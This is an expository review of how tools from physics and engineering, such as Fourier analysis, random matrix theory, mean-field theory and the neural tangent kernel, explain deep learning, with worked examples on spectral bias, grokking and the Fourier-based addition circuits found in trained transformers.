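# Classical tools from physics and engineering in the analysis of deep learning

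## What are the borrowed tools, and what does each one assume?

In deep learning, engineers fit neural networks, which are functions built from many stacked layers, to large collections of examples so that they can recognise images, translate languages or write text. Engineers developed these networks mostly by trial and error, and why they work as well as they do is still largely an open question. One way to address this question is to use methods that physicists, engineers and statisticians developed long ago to study other things, such as vibrating strings, radio signals, atomic nuclei and magnets. These methods include Fourier analysis, filtering and sampling theory, random matrix theory, stability analysis, mean-field theory, statistical physics and sparse coding. Each relies on assumptions that suited its first use, and much of the difficulty in applying it to networks arises where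 those assumptions fail.

### A small network, written out

*Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (Zdeborová, 2020) calls the basic principle of deep learning "pleasantly simple", however complicated the engineering of a commercial system may be. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a table of learned numbers called the weight matrix, W. It then adds a list of constants called the biases, b, and applies a simple nonlinear function, φ, to every number in the result. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2020) writes this as φ(Wx + b). One popular φ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the depth of a network is the number of layers.

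Take a network with two layers and no biases, whose last layer omits φ:

output = W₂ φ(W₁x)

Let the input be x = (2, 1), and let W₁ have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −3). Then W₁x = (3, −1), which the ReLU turns into (3, 0). If W₂ has the single row (2, 5), the output is 2·3 + 5·0 = 6. Without the ReLU, the output would be 1, and the two matrices would merge into a single matrix with the row (7, −13), so one layer could compute the same function as two. The nonlinearity lets a deep network compute functions that a single matrix cannot, but most of the borrowed tools handle it badly.

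Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the output is 6 and the right answer is 5, the squared loss is ½(6 − 5)² = 0.5. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves the weight downhill by that slope times the learning rate η. For the weight 2 in W₂, the slope is 3 (the error, 1, times the activation that the weight multiplies, 3), so with η = 0.1 the weight falls to 1.7. If the other weights stay fixed, the output becomes 5.1 and the loss 0.005. Real training moves all the weights together and repeats the step many times. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the slopes noisy, and this version is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

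### Spectra and derivatives

Several of the tools split an object into components and measure how strong each one is. The set of strengths is the object's spectrum. The type of component depends on the tool.

For a square matrix, the components can be eigenvectors, directions that the matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses but does not otherwise turn. Each eigenvector's scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

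Weight matrices are often not square, and they generally turn their inputs, so researchers mostly use singular values to analyze them. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions (or to zero), and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along those input directions. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) sends (0, 1) to (3, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1). It turns both inputs by a right angle, and its singular values are 3 and 1.

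The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies and gives the size of each. The sequence 3, 1, 3, 1 is a constant 2 plus the wave 1, −1, 1, −1. Its spectrum has a 2 at frequency zero, a 1 at the highest frequency that four samples can represent, and nothing in between. The function that a network computes also has a spectrum, in which low frequencies make up the broad trends across inputs and high frequencies make up the fine detail.

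The last two tools are matrices of derivatives, the Jacobian and the Hessian. The Jacobian holds the first derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Near the input (2, 1), only the first hidden unit of the small network is active, so the output is 2(x₁ + x₂) and the Jacobian is (2, 2). Raising either input by 0.01 therefore raises the output by 0.02. The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describe how the loss surface curves. For the two weights in W₂ alone, its rows are (9, 0) and (0, 0). The loss curves along the first weight but is flat along the second, because the second weight multiplies a zero. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, 9 in this case, is called the sharpness.

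### Why physics seems to fit

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) starts its case from how much of deep learning is open to inspection. The architecture, data, loss and update rule are all written down, and an experimenter who holds the model can log every weight, activation and gradient at every step. Neuroscientists, by comparison, cannot record every synapse in a brain and do not know the rule by which synapses change. The paper argues that the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is "complexity", not "opacity". The known parts interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways, and although anyone can read the training examples one at a time, nobody has a simple description of what natural images or text are like as a whole.

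Statistical physics developed to handle problems like this, where the rules for each part are known but there are far too many parts to follow. Physicists usually predict averages instead, and they accept crude models. Zdeborová's example is the Ising model of magnetism, a collection of tiny magnets that each point up or down. It leaves out quantum mechanics and the details of real materials, but it still explains why a magnet loses its magnetism when heated.

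Simon and his thirteen co-authors want to turn this affinity into a research programme, which they name "learning mechanics". They point to five kinds of existing work: simplified networks with exact solutions, limits of infinite size, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training), and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. They match each to a counterpart in physics. The network with its nonlinearities removed corresponds to the harmonic oscillator. Infinite width corresponds to the limit of infinitely many particles, where physicists derive the gas law PV = nRT, which still works for a real bottle of gas. They would leave the meaning of what a network has learned to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks piece by piece. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic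 interpretability to biology.

The programme requires a learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. The requirements to be predictive and humble are the most demanding, since a theorist must check each major claim by a simple, repeatable measurement and state where the theory stops working. "Useful" here means, among other things, much less tuning of hyperparameters and firmer foundations for AI safety work. The paper is a manifesto in which people already committed to the project answer sceptics who doubt that first-principles theory can extend to large language models. Simon and colleagues concede, though, that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and that no existing framework can reliably predict how fast the loss of a realistic network will fall as the network grows.

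### The tools side by side

The table below uses four terms that need defining. *Linearity* means that the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate responses. The ReLU is not linear, because it maps 3 and −1 to 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but maps their sum, 2, to 2. *Time-invariance* means that delaying an input delays the output and changes nothing else (for images, the input is shifted rather than delayed). A system in *equilibrium* has settled into a state where the probability of each configuration depends only on its energy and the temperature, not on the system's history. *Sparsity* means that only a few of many components are active at once.

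| Tool | Where it comes from | What researchers apply it to in a network | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier analysis | Physics of heat and waves | The function a network computes; periodic patterns in weights and activations | Linearity, if the waves are to pass through without mixing |
| Filtering theory | Electrical engineering | Layers that slide one small set of weights along a signal or image; layers that feed their output back in | Linearity and time-invariance |
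| Sampling theory | Communications engineering | Layers that shrink an image; learning from a finite number of examples | A highest frequency, above which the signal is empty |
| Random matrix theory | Statistics and nuclear physics | Spectra of weight matrices, Jacobians and Hessians | Independent random entries; very large matrices |
| Stability analysis | Mechanics and control engineering | The steps of gradient descent | Linearity close to the point under study |
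| Mean-field theory | Physics of magnets | Signals passing through wide layers; the training of wide networks | Very large width; random starting weights |
| Statistical physics of disordered systems | Theory of spin glasses (disordered magnets) | Generalisation from examples; the shape of the loss surface | Very large size; often equilibrium and unstructured random data |
| Sparse coding | Neuroscience and signal processing | Activations, as sums of a few features | Sparsity; features that add linearly |

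Some of these assumptions hold better than others. Most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small enough neighbourhood, and the Jacobian and the Hessian rely on this, though the network as a whole is not linear. The condition from sampling theory concerns the data. *How can we use tools from signal processing*, a short survey from the IEEE Signal Processing Society, describes a result on how networks generalise that requires the true relation between inputs and outputs to have a highest frequency, or at least to be smooth enough. It is hard to say whether the relation between a photograph and the word "dog" meets this condition.

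Random matrix theory often assumes independent random entries. It describes an untrained network well because engineers draw the starting weights at random, but training then introduces correlations that violate the assumption. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard formula for the eigenvalues of matrices computed from independent random data, holds rigorously only under independence, and that the Hessians of trained networks have more large eigenvalues than the formula allows. Researchers can still use the formula as a null model, the result to expect if the network had learned nothing, and study the departures from it.

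The equilibrium assumption has weaker support. Physicists like to treat the loss as an energy and the noise of SGD as a temperature, which would let them apply thermodynamics. But thermal noise is uniform, while Huang and Deng note that SGD noise varies with the direction, the weights and the data. Training need not reach equilibrium. Huang and Deng also report that nobody has verified for practical architectures the independence assumptions behind an early comparison of loss surfaces with spin glasses.

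All real networks are finite, but many theorists believe that a large network is a slightly noisy copy of an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that no one has made it precise or proved it. They say that a general benefit of finite size that no other method could supply would refute it. They are similarly cautious about sparsity, which interpretability research assumes but which still needs a mathematical statement of when it holds.

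### From magnets to deep networks

The use of physics to study neural networks began in earnest with a model of memory. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, considered N on–off units, all connected to one another with symmetric strengths, and defined a quantity with the same form as the energy of an Ising magnet. No update raises this energy, so the network settles into a local minimum. If the connections are chosen so that the minima sit at stored patterns, the network can recover a pattern from a damaged version. It could hold about 0.15N patterns before recall broke down. Marc Mézard's account in Europhysics News, *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024), traces the idea to spin glasses, whose mixture of aligning and opposing forces gives them many resting states, whereas an ordinary magnet has two. Two results from 1988 widened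 the field. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, used a mean-field theory, exact for infinitely many units, to predict that a randomly connected network passes from rest to chaos at a critical value of its gain (roughly, how strongly the units drive one another). Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many patterns the best possible network of a given size could store, a result that Mézard (1989) soon rederived by a different method in *The space of interactions in neural networks*.

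None of this was yet a theory of deep learning. Zdeborová observes that the early models had random, unstructured inputs and at most two layers, with no known closed-form solution for learning by gradient descent. Interest returned once deep networks began to succeed in practice. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training of deep networks without nonlinearities, under special starting conditions. Within a few years, others had extended the mean-field theory of order and chaos to deep layered networks with random weights, work that Bahri and colleagues review. The Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton in 2024 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024). Hinton had extended Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine, a learning system based on statistical physics. The prize honoured the use of physics to build networks and does not settle whether physics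 can explain the networks that engineers have since built by other means.

### When a borrowed tool counts as a success

We judge each tool here by whether it has predicted a number, or a change in behaviour, that an experiment could have contradicted. Describing a network in another field's terms is easy and proves little, since one can call the loss an energy and still be unable to predict anything about it.

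Hopfield treated the interference between stored patterns as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. For 100 units and 10 patterns, this gave a 0.0091 chance that any one unit would be wrong, and so about a 0.40 chance that a stored pattern would survive without error. In simulation the figure was 0.6. The match is fairly poor, but it is more useful than a perfect analogy because it shows how far the noise assumption can be trusted. Hopfield also predicted how the number of patterns a network can hold at a given error rate grows with the number of units, and simulations with 30 and 100 units agreed. Sompolinsky and colleagues instead predicted that a network's behaviour would change at a specific critical gain.

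If a prediction passes the test on a toy network, that supports a claim only about the toy network. We can't conclude much about deep learning until the same prediction also holds for a trained model with realistic data. A formula fixed before the measurements are made is stronger evidence than one adjusted afterward to fit them.

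## Why do networks learn smooth patterns before detailed ones?

When gradient descent trains a network to fit a curve, the output usually takes on the curve's broad shape early and its fine wiggles much later. In Fourier terms, the low-frequency parts of the error shrink before the high-frequency parts. Two groups noticed this independently in 2018, and their names for it, spectral bias and the frequency principle, are both still in use. This effect is probably the strongest argument for using Fourier analysis in deep learning, because for some simple networks the theory predicts how learning time grows with frequency, and the predictions match experiments.

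Frequency here describes how fast the network's output changes as its input changes, which is different from the frequency of detail within an image. A photograph of gravel has a lot of high-frequency detail, but if small changes to its pixels don't change the label "gravel", the function from photographs to labels varies slowly near that photograph, so the function's frequency is low there.

### Fitting a sum of sine waves

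Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, built a target from ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, up to 50, and sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points. They trained a ReLU network, six layers deep and 256 units wide, for 80,000 steps. Each step used all 200 points, so small-batch noise could not affect the result. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared its amplitude at each of the ten frequencies with the target's.

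The network fitted the lower frequencies first. It did so again in a second version where the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, even though the highest wave then contributed a hundred times as much squared error as the lowest. Rahaman and colleagues also nudged the weights of a trained network in random directions, which damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones. This suggests that fine detail needs weights that are precisely tuned to one another.

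Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, saw the same order in a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units and a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, tanh, in place of the ReLU. Not every step-by-step method starts with the low frequencies, however. They compared a network with the Jacobi method, which solves a differential equation by repeatedly correcting the value at each grid point from its neighbours. On Poisson's equation, which gives the electric potential around a set of charges, the network first removed the error at the lower of the frequencies they tracked, whereas the Jacobi method first removed it at the higher ones. Each Jacobi pass multiplies the error in wave k by cos(kπ/n) on a grid of n intervals. For small k this factor is barely below 1, so the error in these waves shrinks slowly.

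### The neural tangent kernel

The usual explanation starts with how a training step on one example changes the outputs for others. In the small network from the previous section, the input (2, 1) had hidden activations (3, 0) and an output that was too high by 1, and one step lowered the first weight in W₂ from 2 to 1.7. The input (1, 1), with hidden activations (2, 0), also uses that weight, so its output fell from 4 to 3.4 even though the network had not trained on it. The output for (1, −1) stayed at 20 because its hidden activations are (0, 4), so the changed weight is multiplied by 0.

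A single number predicts each of these changes. For each of the two inputs, list the slope of the output with respect to every trained weight, multiply the lists entry by entry, and add up the products:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) · (∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over the weights w

Here f is the function the network computes. For the weights in W₂, the slopes are the hidden activations, so K between (2, 1) and (1, 1) is 3·2 + 0·0 = 6. The change in the second output is −η × error × K = −0.1 × 1 × 6 = −0.6, as above. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced K in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). They showed that K stays fixed throughout training in the limit of infinite width, if the weights are scaled suitably.

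With many training examples, K becomes a square table with one entry for each pair. Let r be the list of errors, one per example. A small step of gradient descent on the squared loss turns r into r − ηKr. If K is fixed, r splits into the eigenvectors of K, which researchers call modes, and each mode shrinks independently of the rest. Every step multiplies the error in mode k by 1 − ηλ_k, where λ_k is the mode's eigenvalue. After t steps the remaining fraction is

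(1 − ηλ_k)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλ_k t)

An example with two neighbouring inputs shows why smooth modes have large eigenvalues. Suppose K is 2 between each input and itself, and 1 between the two. This is the matrix from the previous section, with eigenvalue 3 for the mode (1, 1) and 1 for the mode (1, −1). If both outputs are too high by the same amount, correcting one also helps correct the other, and with η = 0.1 the error falls by 30% per step. If one output is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the corrections partly cancel, and the error falls by only 10% per step. After ten steps, about 3% of the shared error and 35% of the opposing error remain. Neighbours have similar errors in a smooth pattern and often have opposite errors in a detailed one, so a network whose kernel is large for nearby inputs learns smooth patterns faster.

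### How much longer do high frequencies take?

Learning speeds can differ greatly between frequencies. Suppose λ_k is proportional to 1/k², and ηλ₁ = 0.01. Cutting an error to 5% of its starting size takes about 3/(ηλ_k) steps, which is 300 steps for frequency 1 and 30,000 for frequency 10. After the first 300 steps, 97% of the error at frequency 10 remains.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues derived this 1/k² rule in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are spread evenly around a circle. K then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its modes are sine and cosine waves. The derivation relies on an earlier convergence theorem, which assumes that only the first layer is trained and that the width grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples,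 that factor alone is 10²¹.

Basri and colleagues then tested the rule on networks far smaller than that, measuring how long each took to fit a single wave, sampled at 1,001 points, to within 5%. For a two-layer network with 4,000 units, the time grew as k^1.94. A network with five hidden layers gave the same exponent, and one with ten hidden layers and shortcut connections between them gave 2.11. The researchers scaled the predicted curves to match the measured times, but they did not adjust the exponent of 2, which came from the theory.

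The same calculation predicts that a two-layer network without biases cannot learn odd frequencies of 3 or higher, because their eigenvalues are all zero. Such a network should learn a wave of frequency 4 but never one of frequency 3, which is an exception to the pattern of learning lower frequencies first. In the experiment, 1,800 iterations of training on odd frequencies did not significantly change the error.

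The predicted gap widens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the time to learn a pattern of frequency k grows as k^d, so in ten dimensions doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by about a thousand. If images filled the space of possible pixel values evenly, networks could hardly learn anything beyond the lowest frequencies. Real images occupy a small and irregular part of that space, and the bias toward smooth patterns depends on which part they occupy.

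### The order depends on the data

*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) points out that most practical training sets are highly clustered, and that networks show the bias on them even though the theory for evenly spread data does not apply. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) partly extended the theory to uneven data in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*. They divided the circle into regions, each with a constant density of examples, and proved that the time to learn a pattern of frequency k grows as k²/p*, where p* is the lowest density on the circle. For spheres in higher dimensions, their experiments suggest k^d/p*, but they have no proof.

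This matters for early stopping, the practice of halting training before a network fits the noise in its data. A network may fit the noise where examples are plentiful before it has learned the broad trend where they are scarce. In one illustration by Basri and colleagues, the network took 40 epochs (passes through the data) to fit the slow wave well in the sparse half of the circle. By then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half.

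The bias also depends on the shape of the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained the network to fit waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The bias weakened as the number of petals increased, because their formula for the curve makes the distance from the centre rise and fall once per petal. On a flower with 20 petals, a wave of frequency 20 that is in step with the petals is therefore a rescaled version of that distance, which varies slowly across the plane.

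So learning low frequencies first is a special case of the more general rule that a network first learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, relate those eigenvalues to the data for very deep networks. They study fully connected networks whose starting weights and biases have a critical scale, the only one at which similarities between inputs can remain informative through any number of layers. They prove that as the width and then the depth go to infinity, the NTK becomes exactly proportional to the table of correlations between the network's outputs, and these correlations depend on those between the inputs. Training therefore favours the main modes of the dataset. They assume a bounded, smooth nonlinearity such as tanh, which excludes the ReLU.

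The main modes need not be smooth in any obvious ordering of the data. In a row of four inputs, for example, the first might resemble the third and the second might resemble the fourth. If K is 1 between each input and itself, 0.9 between inputs that resemble each other, and 0.1 otherwise, then the fastest wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, has an eigenvalue of 1.7. The slower pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 has an eigenvalue of 0.1, so its error shrinks 17 times more slowly. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) recounts an earlier result of this kind, that networks without nonlinearities learn at rates set by the spectrum of the input covariance matrix, which describes how the inputs vary together.

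*General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) studies models that add up fixed functions and train only the coefficients, which makes the equation for the error exact. At any one frequency, a training step damps the error and mixes in errors from other frequencies. The mixing disappears only when the modes are pure waves, as they are for evenly spread data on a circle. Wang and Gu split the damping into capacity, which is how much of a wave the model can represent, and speed, which is how fast it learns that part. A weak high-frequency response may therefore mean that the model could never fit the wave, however long it trained.

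They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the model's response relative to the target approaches zero at very high frequencies throughout training. They also give conditions under which the lower of two frequencies is learned first, but state that their principle does not guarantee this order in general. These models are much simpler than neural networks, but a network with a fixed kernel also trains linearly, so its modes need not be pure waves either.

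### Fourier features and other remedies

This bias can be a problem when the target has fine detail. A network that maps positions in a picture to colours has to reproduce sharp edges, and one that solves a differential equation may have to capture fast oscillations. A common remedy is to replace the input position x with Fourier features, sin(2πbx) and cos(2πbx), for several chosen values of b. With b = 10, a target wave of frequency 10 is identical to one of the inputs, so the network only has to pass it through. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) covers this method together with spectral bias.

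Fourier features make the kernel favour a band of frequencies, which someone has to choose. If every frequency b is too high, neighbouring inputs have unrelated features. Correcting the network's output at one input then no longer helps at its neighbours, so the network can fit every training example without learning the function between them.

Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, tests a different remedy on one-dimensional problems. The method multiplies each ReLU feature by a small tent-shaped window, so that the feature acts only on part of the line. In ordinary curve fitting, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5 for models of the same size, and the benefit persisted when the hidden layer was also trained.

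When the loss was instead the energy associated with Poisson's equation, the windows reversed the order of learning, and the spread of rates still grew as the square of the model's size. A preconditioner fixed this by rescaling the gradient steps so that all modes shrank at similar rates. An architecture that removes the bias for one loss can therefore fail to remove it for another.

Xu and colleagues suggested first training a network to learn the low frequencies of the solution, then using the Jacobi method to quickly remove the remaining high-frequency error. Switching too early leaves the Jacobi method with low-frequency error, which it handles badly, and switching too late wastes time training the network on high frequencies.

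Physicists have also used this bias to compute correlation functions, which describe how fluctuations at different points are related in systems such as a magnet at its critical temperature. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a symmetry equation, each correlation function's leading behaviour near zero, and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions satisfy these conditions, but the networks came within a few percent of the known answers across a wide range of theories. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the bias towards smooth functions.

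Ordinary polynomials with a penalty on the wiggly terms also worked when the penalty was well chosen, but it is unclear how to choose it without knowing the answer. So smoothness seems to account for most of the success, and the network provides a good amount of it by default.

### Measuring frequency in images and text

A curve has one input, so its frequencies lie along a single axis. A network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images, has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and the number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Nobody can compute the full Fourier transform of a function with that many inputs, so researchers use substitutes.

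Xu and colleagues measured frequency in image data in two ways. In the projection method, they took the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most and computed a one-dimensional Fourier transform along it. In the filtering method, they averaged the labels of nearby images to get the low-frequency part and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. The low-frequency error fell first in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, including those with VGG16, a much larger network than the others they tried. The filtering method covers all directions at once, but it treats images as nearby only if their pixel values are close, and two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixel values.

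Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the MNIST labels as noise. Low-frequency noise hurt performance on held-out images, but high-frequency noise barely affected the best score because the network learned the digits before the noise. They then replaced the waves with the eigenfunctions of a standard similarity measure between images, ordered from smooth to wiggly. The network matched the true labels at around the 200th iteration and fitted the noise later.

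*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) makes this substitution part of the definition, which is to choose an operator, expand the error in its eigenfunctions, and see which parts shrink first. The choice of operator matters a great deal. Dolean, for example, uses the eigenvectors of the model's own table of feature overlaps. The algebra above then guarantees that the error shrinks first in the modes with large eigenvalues, so the only thing left to test is whether those modes look smooth.

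Text is harder still, because there is no small step from one word to the next. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding Fourier analysis for strings of bits. It replaces waves with parities, each of which records whether a chosen group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The size of the group serves as the frequency, so the parity of the whole string has the highest frequency, and flipping any bit changes it. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs to a ten-bit parity function, and its output on the full set was wrong at almost every frequency.

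The experiments of Rahaman, Xu and Basri used curves and images, so they are not direct evidence of the order in which a language model learns patterns. One could try something similar for language by counting how many words must be taken together to determine the next one.

### When the kernel moves

The formula exp(−ηλ_k t) requires a fixed kernel, but the kernel usually changes in practical networks. Researchers call training "lazy" when the kernel barely changes and "feature learning" when it changes substantially. During feature learning, the eigenvalues and modes change too, so a pattern that the network learns slowly at first can become faster to learn once the network has built features that suit it. Basri and colleagues cite evidence that fixed-kernel models still perform somewhat worse than ordinary networks, which suggests that changes to the kernel are useful.

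Some arguments for the bias do not assume a fixed kernel. Xu and colleagues proved that in a one-hidden-layer tanh network with small weights, the lower of two frequencies has the larger effect on the gradient for all but a tiny fraction of weight settings. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this to deeper networks by linking the smoothness of the network to how fast the loss falls off with frequency. But Wang and Gu point out that such results describe gradients and changes during training, but do not give the time a particular wave takes to reach a given error. The precise learning times come from the fixed-kernel theory, which Basri and colleagues found fitted "real, albeit simple, networks". They left open its relevance to large practical systems.

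## What has Fourier analysis found inside trained networks?

The previous section discussed the spectra of the functions that networks compute. Researchers can also take the Fourier transform of a network's weights and activations, and this has let them write down most of the algorithm learned by small networks that do modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

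### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, turns each token (a word, part of a word or, here, a whole number) into a learned list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that resemble the small network in the first section, transform that information. The transformer then outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. This one had a single layer, with embeddings of 128 numbers and an MLP of 512 units, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It received 4 and 5 as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from the examples that 5 comes after 4.

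Each of the 128 embedding coordinates has 113 values, one per number, so it can be split into waves. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the number runs from 0 to 112 and wraps around to 0. Random embeddings would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. The trained embeddings had sizeable components at only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

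A cosine and a sine of frequency k together place the number n on a circle, at the angle 2πkn/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which wrap around in the right way without any extra step. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, and can combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

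For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, the angle for 3 is 216° and the angle for 4 is 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81. This is the cosine of 144°, the angle for the answer, 2.

To score a candidate answer c, the network adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P) over its frequencies, where P is the modulus. Every wave is at its peak when c is right. Here are the scores for 3 + 4 modulo 5:

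| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Several frequencies separate the right answer from wrong ones much better than one does. Modulo 113, the wave with k = 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbour 0.998. If the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

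A sum of these cosines, with one fitted weight per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Stronger evidence comes from ablations, experiments that delete part of a network and measure the effect. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also deleted the ten directions in the MLP's activations that the logits depend on (a cosine and a sine for each frequency). This raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same score.

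The result has held in other small models. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that five Fourier components of the MLP activations were sufficient and necessary in models that do modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric scheme in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

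### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues' network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers then suspected that transformers caused it, until others saw it in simpler networks.

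The Fourier analysis gave two measures of changes in the network that the flat test curve does not show. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls once the wave algorithm starts to work. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. A memorised answer should be spread over many frequencies, so the excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorisation and rises as it starts to rely on the waves.

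Until about epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the training and test losses hardly changed. The wave algorithm was therefore forming thousands of epochs before the test loss dropped. That drop came only in the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, probably drove the change, because the wave algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

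These measures work only in hindsight, because you need the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. In 2023 Varma and colleagues gave a related account, which explains grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that differ in how efficiently they use their weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this account led them to predict, and then observe, "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising, and "semi-grokking", in which the delayed improvement is only partial. But their argument is about efficiency, so it would also apply to circuits that have nothing to do with waves.

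### Ordinary addition in language models

Waves also turned up in language models doing ordinary addition, which was a surprise because ordinary sums do not wrap around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, to add numbers up to 260 with 99.74% accuracy. They then took the Fourier transform, across the possible answers, of what each attention and MLP block added to the logits. They found some slow waves, along with strong ones that repeat about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers.

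For 15 + 93, the wave of period 2 favours even numbers and the wave of period 10 favours numbers that end in 8. Neither can tell 108 from 98 or 118. A slow wave favours numbers in the region of 108 but is too broad to pick one out. Added together, they peak at 108. Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out the slow or the fast waves, with the following effect on accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
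|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this explanation. Removing the low-frequency components from the MLPs made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100, though it still got the last digit right. When the high-frequency components were removed from attention instead, the model missed by less than 6.

The waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. GPT-2-XL trained only on addition had no such waves and reached 94.44% accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors. GPT-2-small trained from scratch reached 53.95%. When Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

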